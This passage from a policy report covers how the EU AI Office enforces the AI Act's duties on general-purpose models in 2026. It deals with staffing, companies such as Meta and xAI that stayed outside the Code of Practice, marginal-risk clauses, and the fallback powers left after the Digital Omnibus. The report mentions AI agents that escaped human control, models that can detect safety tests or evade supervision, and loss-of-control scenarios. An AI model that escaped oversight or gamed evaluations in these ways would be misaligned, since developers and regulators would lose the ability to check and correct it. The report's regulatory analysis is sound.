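To qualify for the later date, Llama 4 and Grok 4 must also have reached the European market before the cut-off, since a release elsewhere does not count. A company might argue that a newer version is only an update of an older model and should share its extra time. xAI could argue this for Grok 4.1 if it developed that model from Grok 4. The argument would be much harder to make for a model trained from scratch after August 2025.

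Grok 4.6 is probably available in the EU. xAI offers it through several cloud services that have European customers, and the press had expected a European release of Grok 4.5 in late July. Neither fact confirms that Grok 4.6 is available there, since a company can block a model in particular regions.

It is less clear whether Meta's newest models are on the EU market. Meta uses Muse Spark in its assistant and sells outside developers access to Muse Spark 1.1. Offering either service in the EU would put the model on the market there, but Meta has withheld models from Europe before, so a US release does not establish that a model is available in the EU. When asked in September about the models involved in the summer's incidents, the Commission declined to discuss particular versions or their availability in the EU, according to etailment.

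If Meta kept every Muse model out of the EU, the AI Office would have little to enforce against it before August 2027, and refusing the Code would have had almost no consequences for Meta until then. If Europeans can use Muse Spark 1.1, Meta already has to show that it complies with Article 53 and, if the model poses systemic risk, with Article 55.

### New procedures for chatbots and platforms

The AI Office also supervises some finished products. The 2026 amendments put it in charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Meta's assistant and the Grok chatbot fall into the first group. For these products, the office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose recurring penalties.

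On 12 October the Commission published draft rules for such cases, which Rijo (2026) examined in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, but the total could not exceed ten years. If the period began in January 2027, for example, it would end in January 2032, but a qualifying step in 2031 would extend it to 2036. No further step could extend it beyond January 2037.

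Under the draft, companies could examine the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The draft also sets out how the Commission must protect business secrets. Consultation closed on 9 November, and adoption is planned before the end of the year.

The same office enforces both these rules and the separate duty to assess loss of control, which applies to models and already has its own Commission procedural regulation. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. xAI could therefore face formal proceedings over Grok's images before anyone rules on its safety framework.

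### How many people do this work

A Commission official put the AI Office's staff at 145 in July 2026, across six teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, together about half of the office.

Other counts differ slightly. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported in June that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Staff turnover or different counting methods could explain the gap. All three figures suggest a safety team of roughly 40.

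The chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers. A team of 38 would have two to eight people for each developer, and they would also have to write guidance, build test environments and follow the research. That might be enough people to read Model Reports carefully, but it would be a small staff for repeating a developer's tests, which can take a company's own specialists weeks.

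The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its enforcement tasks, which would bring the total to 183, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

The AI Office relies partly on outsiders to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint from such a business can be the basis for a formal request. An employee's report could be particularly valuable when the developer is outside the Code, because the AI Office knows less about that developer's methods.

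### Calls for speed and threats from Washington

In a letter shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models. She said cyber risks might be a good place to start, but that regulators should not neglect loss of control simply because there had been no visible warning.

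By that measure the office has made a mixed start. It sent its first requests within about three weeks, and its second round dealt with agents that had escaped human control. But four months after gaining its powers, it had not publicly done more than ask questions. In November another group of organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

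The US government, by contrast, has pushed against enforcement. Soares reported that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine against Meta or xAI under the AI Act could provoke the same reaction, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

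There is no direct evidence that the threats have slowed enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission fined Google despite a tense relationship with Washington, and it later named two American companies when it announced its follow-up questions. Four months is also a short time to gather evidence, hear a company's defence and reach a decision that could survive in court, especially with a team of about 40. However, outside observers could not easily tell whether a delay was due to this work or to political caution.

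The pressure may also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk describes. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that several American states have begun their own inquiries into the incidents. With American authorities asking similar questions, it would be harder to portray the Commission's requests as an attack on American companies.

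## What holdouts do to a regime that relies on signatures

The number of companies that had signed the whole Code fell from 28 in mid-April 2026 to 21 by 1 August, the day before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. In early September the Commission still listed the same 21, plus xAI for one chapter. Meta is one of several holdouts, developers that have signed none of the Code or only some of the chapters that apply to them.

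### Who is on the list and who is missing

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Whole Code, large international developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Whole Code, others | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
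| On the list in April, gone by August | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| Never on these lists | Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer |

Between the April and August copies of the list, AI Studio Delta was the only company that joined, and eight names disappeared. The European Commission does not give a reason on the list. The eight organisations may have withdrawn before enforcement began, or the Commission may have removed them because they don't develop general-purpose models. None of them is known for training one, and the signature form was open to "potential future" providers. Either way, their departure hardly affects the risk of loss of control, because they were not building the most capable models.

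More important, the list of signatories barely grew. It had about 26 companies on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and 28 eight months later. Almost every large developer that signed did so within a month of the Code's publication, and neither Meta nor any Chinese company joined as enforcement approached.

The Chinese developers may be harder for the AI Office to influence than Meta. Meta has offices, advertisers and hundreds of millions of users in Europe, so an order to withdraw a product would hurt it. A developer that gives its model's weights away and earns little in Europe has less to lose, and the EU would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with few assets there. Some Chinese companies still answered the AI Office's August requests. Whether a Chinese developer has duties under Article 55 depends on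 how much computing power its model took to train and whether the model is on the EU market.

### Costs that holdouts avoid

A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter promises to give outside evaluators time and access before it releases a model, and to write a detailed report for the AI Office. A holdout that does less could release a similar model sooner and more cheaply. It would still benefit if the signatories' caution made governments and customers trust AI more. Economists call this free-riding, and it can weaken the signatories' commitment.

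Signatories discussed this problem with the AI Office at a meeting on 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The meeting dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, which cover cases where a developer considers advancing its own model's capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

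Alder, the invented developer whose model Alder-4 maintains its own training code, shows how such a clause could spread risk. Suppose Alder finds the model's risk unacceptable and holds it back. A competitor outside the Code then releases an equally dangerous model. Alder invokes its clause and releases Alder-4, arguing that doing so would add little to the existing danger. The next developer can then cite Alder's release to justify its own.

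For chemical weapons this argument has some force, because a second model that gives the same dangerous instructions adds little for someone who already has the first. It is much weaker for loss of control, where each model is a separate source of danger. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing the second would nearly double the chance of at least one escape:

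1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

CADE does not name any signatory that has used such a clause, and the competitor that provokes its use could equally be another signatory. Holdouts also save less than it seems, because Article 55 applies to them as well as to signatories. Meta still paid for much of the work when it tested Muse Spark, brought in Apollo Research and published unflattering results. The savings would be largest for a developer that did only the minimum the Act could be read to require.

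### Choosing chapters

xAI's partial signature could encourage other companies to sign only the chapters they would have followed anyway. The Code would then be of least help on the subjects where developers and the regulator disagree most, and the AI Office would have to judge each company's own methods on exactly those subjects.

More than a year after xAI announced that it would sign only part of the code, it was still the only partial signatory. Google signed the Copyright chapter despite its own complaint about copyright, which The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported the day before xAI's decision. A company that opts out of a chapter also has to prove its compliance on that subject in another way, which makes opting out less attractive.

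The Commission was probably right to accept xAI's partial signature, as far as loss-of-control risk is concerned. If it had insisted on all three chapters, xAI might have signed none, and the AI Office could not now hold it to a promise of outside evaluation. It would be more worrying if a frontier developer signed the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the safety chapter. The Commission seems to allow this too, since its answers on signing refer to "any opt-out from chapters", but no company has tried it.

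### Leaving, or refusing the next version

Signatories may leave at any time and need not sign a revised Code, so the large ones have some leverage over the first review. That review is due by July 2027 if the two-year period runs from publication.

If the AI Office wanted the next version of the code to require a scenario in which people gradually stop supervising a model, OpenAI or Google could threaten not to sign. The office would then have to decide whether the measure was worth losing one of its most important signatories. Meta's experience makes such a threat more credible, because Meta has stayed outside the code for well over a year without any known sanction.

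No large signatory has publicly made such a threat. A company that did so and followed through would have to explain its methods to the AI Office from the beginning, and would probably attract attention at an awkward moment. The Commission also has some leverage. It must publish an assessment of whether a code covers the duties in the Act, so it could refuse to accept a version that the signatories had weakened too much. The Commission has not explained the standing of a company that keeps to the old text after a new one comes out.

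### The precedent of the disinformation code

Twitter, which xAI's owner Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. Signatories had promised, among other things, to stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread disinformation, to label political advertisements and to work with fact-checkers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had also signed.

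Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible at the time, replied that Twitter's legal obligations remained, meaning those under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which began to apply to the largest platforms that August. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, in December 2023. Two years later it imposed its first fine, €120 million, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. Leaving the code was not among the infringements, and refusing to sign the general-purpose AI code does not infringe the AI Act either.

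The other large platforms did not follow Twitter in leaving the code, but they changed their behaviour later, when it was about to gain more legal weight. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. From then on, following the code could count as reducing the risks that the DSA obliges platforms to address, and independent auditors would check whether platforms kept their commitments.

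Before the change took effect, platforms could revise the list of commitments they accepted. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not take on the fact-checking commitments for its search engine or YouTube. Other large platforms also dropped measures they had accepted in 2022 while remaining signatories.

Selective signing therefore did more damage to the disinformation code than Twitter's departure did. The general-purpose AI code is less exposed to selective signing, because a developer can leave out a whole chapter but not individual measures within it. But the platforms cut their commitments when auditors were about to start checking them, and AI developers could do the same now that the AI Office is beginning to check what they do under the AI code.

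The DSA also treats refusal more severely than the AI Act does. Under its recital 104, if a platform refuses an invitation to take part in a code of conduct without a proper explanation, the Commission may consider this when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the Commission cannot hold Meta's brief explanation on LinkedIn against it in the same way.

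### Scarce staff and the chance of scrutiny

A signatory's documents follow a structure the AI Office knows. Meta's framework has its own definitions, thresholds and ratings, so an official must first work out how they relate to the Act. Each holdout gives the office another method to learn, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people there work on enforcement.

The legislators knew about the shortage. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, they wrote that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. In the final text, this is "without prejudice" to the EU's budget procedure (Council of the EU, 2026), so the recital does not guarantee any posts.

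An example with invented numbers shows why staffing affects the decision to sign. Two companies, Birch and Cedar, are deciding whether to sign the Code. The figures are in millions of euros a year and cover only what each choice costs beyond the work the Act requires either way.

- Signing costs Birch 10. It costs Cedar 18, because Cedar publishes its models' weights and finds some of the safeguards harder to apply.
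- Staying outside costs either company 2, for the gap analysis.
- If the AI Office examines a holdout in depth, this costs the company another 40 in staff time, lawyers, delays and possible penalties.

If *p* is the chance of an in-depth examination, the expected cost of staying outside is:

2 + 40*p*

| Chance of an in-depth examination | Expected cost of staying outside | Birch (signing costs 10) | Cedar (signing costs 18) |
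|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | Stays outside | Stays outside |
| 20% | 10 | Indifferent | Stays outside |
| 30% | 14 | Signs | Stays outside |
| 50% | 22 | Signs | Signs |

At 30%, the two companies make opposite choices even though they agree about how strict the regulator is. Google and Meta could have disagreed for a similar reason.

The chance of an examination also depends on how many companies stay outside. Suppose the AI Office has enough specialists to examine two holdouts in depth each year. With four holdouts, each has a 50% chance of examination, and both Birch and Cedar would rather sign. With ten, the chance falls to 20% and Birch no longer gains anything by signing. With 20, the chance is 10%, staying outside costs an average of 6, and neither company signs. Each new holdout makes it safer for the others to stay outside, so a code can keep nearly all its signatories for years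 and then lose many of them quickly.

The AI Office can slow this down by choosing its targets. If it announced that it would always examine the holdout with the most capable model, that company would be certain to be examined, however many small developers also stayed outside the code. Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models would have this effect.

The example leaves out some benefits of signing. Google and Microsoft sell AI to European businesses and may win customers by signing, which would lower their net cost. The example also treats every examination as equally expensive, although a fine near the legal maximum would cost Meta billions. The office's only known follow-up questions went to two signatories, not to holdouts.

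### How the Code reaches companies that refuse it

Holdouts cannot ignore the Code, because the AI Office will compare their measures with it and signatories' practices help define the state of the art that Article 55 requires. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all test for loss of control with outside evaluators, Meta will find it harder to argue that internal tests are enough.

Meta's framework, which repeats some of the Code's wording, is the best evidence of this effect, although Californian law may explain part of the change. Virkkunen's remark in November about outside experts also suggests it.

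In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the legislators described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and wrote that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". That contradicts what some signatories may have heard from their lawyers, since UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) advised that signing should bring such a presumption. A holdout such as Meta could argue that if following the Code does not prove compliance, departing from it does not prove a breach. That is correct, but Meta would still need to show that its own method works.

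### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce in early 2026 as a forum for companies that have signed the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that membership is optional but most signatories joined. Members discuss how to apply the commitments and learn what the regulator expects. They may also comment on guidance documents, though this does not replace public consultation. The office must call at least one meeting a year and had held four by mid-July.

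A company outside the Taskforce misses meetings like the one in July. There, the AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses and explained how a developer can study how people use a model after its release and include the results in its risk assessment. This matters for loss of control, because a model may behave differently in real work than in tests. The office also reviewed the measure under which signatories tell rightholders about their web crawlers, including whether the crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may copy from a website.

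Meta can read the AI Office's high-level summaries of the signatories' discussions, but it cannot ask questions in the meetings, describe practical difficulties or hear how Google solved the same problems. Its competitors are therefore helping to settle, without Meta, what vague terms such as "appropriate" mean. The AI Office may later apply those meanings when judging whether Meta's measures are adequate.

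The loss is limited, because Meta can still talk to the AI Office privately and respond to public consultations, and the Taskforce cannot change the Code or the Act. The arrangement also carries a risk for the public, because companies are discussing the interpretation of their own obligations with their regulator, and the summaries leave out whatever is commercially confidential. xAI appears eligible for membership, because the published description does not exclude companies that signed only one chapter.

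The AI Office modelled the Taskforce on the disinformation code's permanent task force, according to Werner. That body continued after Twitter left but could not stop the remaining members from dropping commitments. A forum can help companies that want to comply, but it offers nothing to one that has decided the commitments are too burdensome.

### What the Commission can do if signatures are not enough

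The AI Act originally gave the Commission three alternatives to relying on companies' signatures, but the Digital Omnibus removed one of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the Act's text.

| Fallback | What it does | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General validity, Article 56(6) | The Commission approves a code for the whole EU | Abolished |
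| Common rules, Article 56(9) | The Commission writes binding detail for all developers | Still available, under narrow conditions |
| Harmonised standards, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | Developers that follow them gain a presumption of conformity | Unchanged |

The first power allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". It probably did not allow the Commission to impose the Code on Meta. The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for codes that companies can rely on in every member state, and those codes bind only the companies that join them. The legislators justified removing the power by saying that the codes' limited legal effect made formal approval unnecessary.

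Article 56(9) allows the Commission to set common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and these would also apply to companies that have not signed the Code, including Meta. A committee of member states' representatives would have to vote on the rules. But the Commission may use this power only if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate. The Code came out three weeks before that deadline, and the AI Office has found it adequate.

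A large developer's refusal to sign therefore does not trigger common rules. Even a mass departure might not, because the assessment concerns whether the text covers the duties in the Act, which does not depend on signatures. The Commission could argue that a code nobody follows is inadequate, because the amended Article 56(6) also obliges it to monitor whether codes achieve their objectives, and such a code would achieve very little. However, Article 56(6) mentions coverage and objectives separately, so a holdout could reply that failure to achieve the objectives does not make the text inadequate.

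Common rules would also be a strange response to one holdout. To introduce them, the AI Office would have to declare the Code inadequate after Google, OpenAI and the others had spent more than a year implementing it. Signatories would lose the benefit of having signed, while Meta would only have to follow the same new rules as everyone else. Common rules would make more sense if experience shows that the Code itself is too weak, for example because its tests fail to detect models that evade supervision.

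Harmonised standards would reward any company that follows them, including Meta, but adoption is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute expects them in August 2027 or later. The Omnibus tells the Commission to request additional standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems, so this would not speed up standards for general-purpose models.

Once a standard on loss of control exists, Meta could go from having no recognised way to show compliance to having the one with the strongest legal protection, without ever signing the Code.

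Until then, the Commission's practical fallback against a single company is to enforce the Act, which requires no signature.

### Does the Code work anyway?

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, was optimistic in his August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. He said that nearly all the companies that mattered had signed. Before the Code, each developer had chosen its own safety practices, so one tested for cyber-attacks and another for persuasion, and none was best at everything. He expected a common list of risks to raise standards among the best developers and hoped it would do the same among the worst. He guessed that companies would have to meet about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026.

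Campos did not expect Meta's absence to ruin this. He thought Meta would look for easy interpretations of the law, such as a notice on the download page telling people not to use a model in the EU, and that the AI Office would reject them and gradually increase the pressure. He could imagine a fine of 3% or 4% of global revenue within 12 to 18 months, though the Act's ceiling is 3%. By early December 2026, 16 months later, there had been no fine and no public sign that the office had begun increasing pressure on Meta in particular.

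His prediction about standards has held up better, but not in a way that separates signatories from holdouts. Campos considered it very important that companies describe the disasters they are trying to prevent, because outsiders can't otherwise judge whether a threshold is sensible. In 2025 he said almost no company did this publicly, and named Meta as the exception. Meta has since published four scenarios for loss of control, while xAI, which promised to write scenarios when it signed the chapter, has published none.

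Other critics doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. In their July 2026 letter, which Soares quotes, civil-society groups and researchers warned the Commission that the rules would lose credibility unless it was willing to impose penalties when warranted. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to the intrusion at Hugging Face with "silence". These critics mainly want the Commission to enforce existing law. Turning the Code's measures into binding rules would go further. It would remove the cost advantage of staying outside the Code and spare the AI Office from assessing a different method for every holdout.

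Binding rules would also have drawbacks. Test methods for loss of control are still changing quickly, and a rule that fixed today's methods could require developers to run tests that newer models can detect. Companies could challenge the rules in court, and member states would have to agree on them while the EU is trying to simplify its technology laws. A compromise would be to make a few measures compulsory, such as outside evaluation of the most capable models, and leave the detail to a code. The Commission would probably need a change to the Act to do this, given the conditions in Article 56(9).

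American experience in the same months suggests that full participation is a poor measure of success. Meta and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, as did Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Its terms include controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways, but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Nobody held out, perhaps because a company that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment.

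The accord could still be useful in Europe. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. If Meta keeps to these dates, it will soon have an external assessment of its controls, which the AI Office can ask to see.
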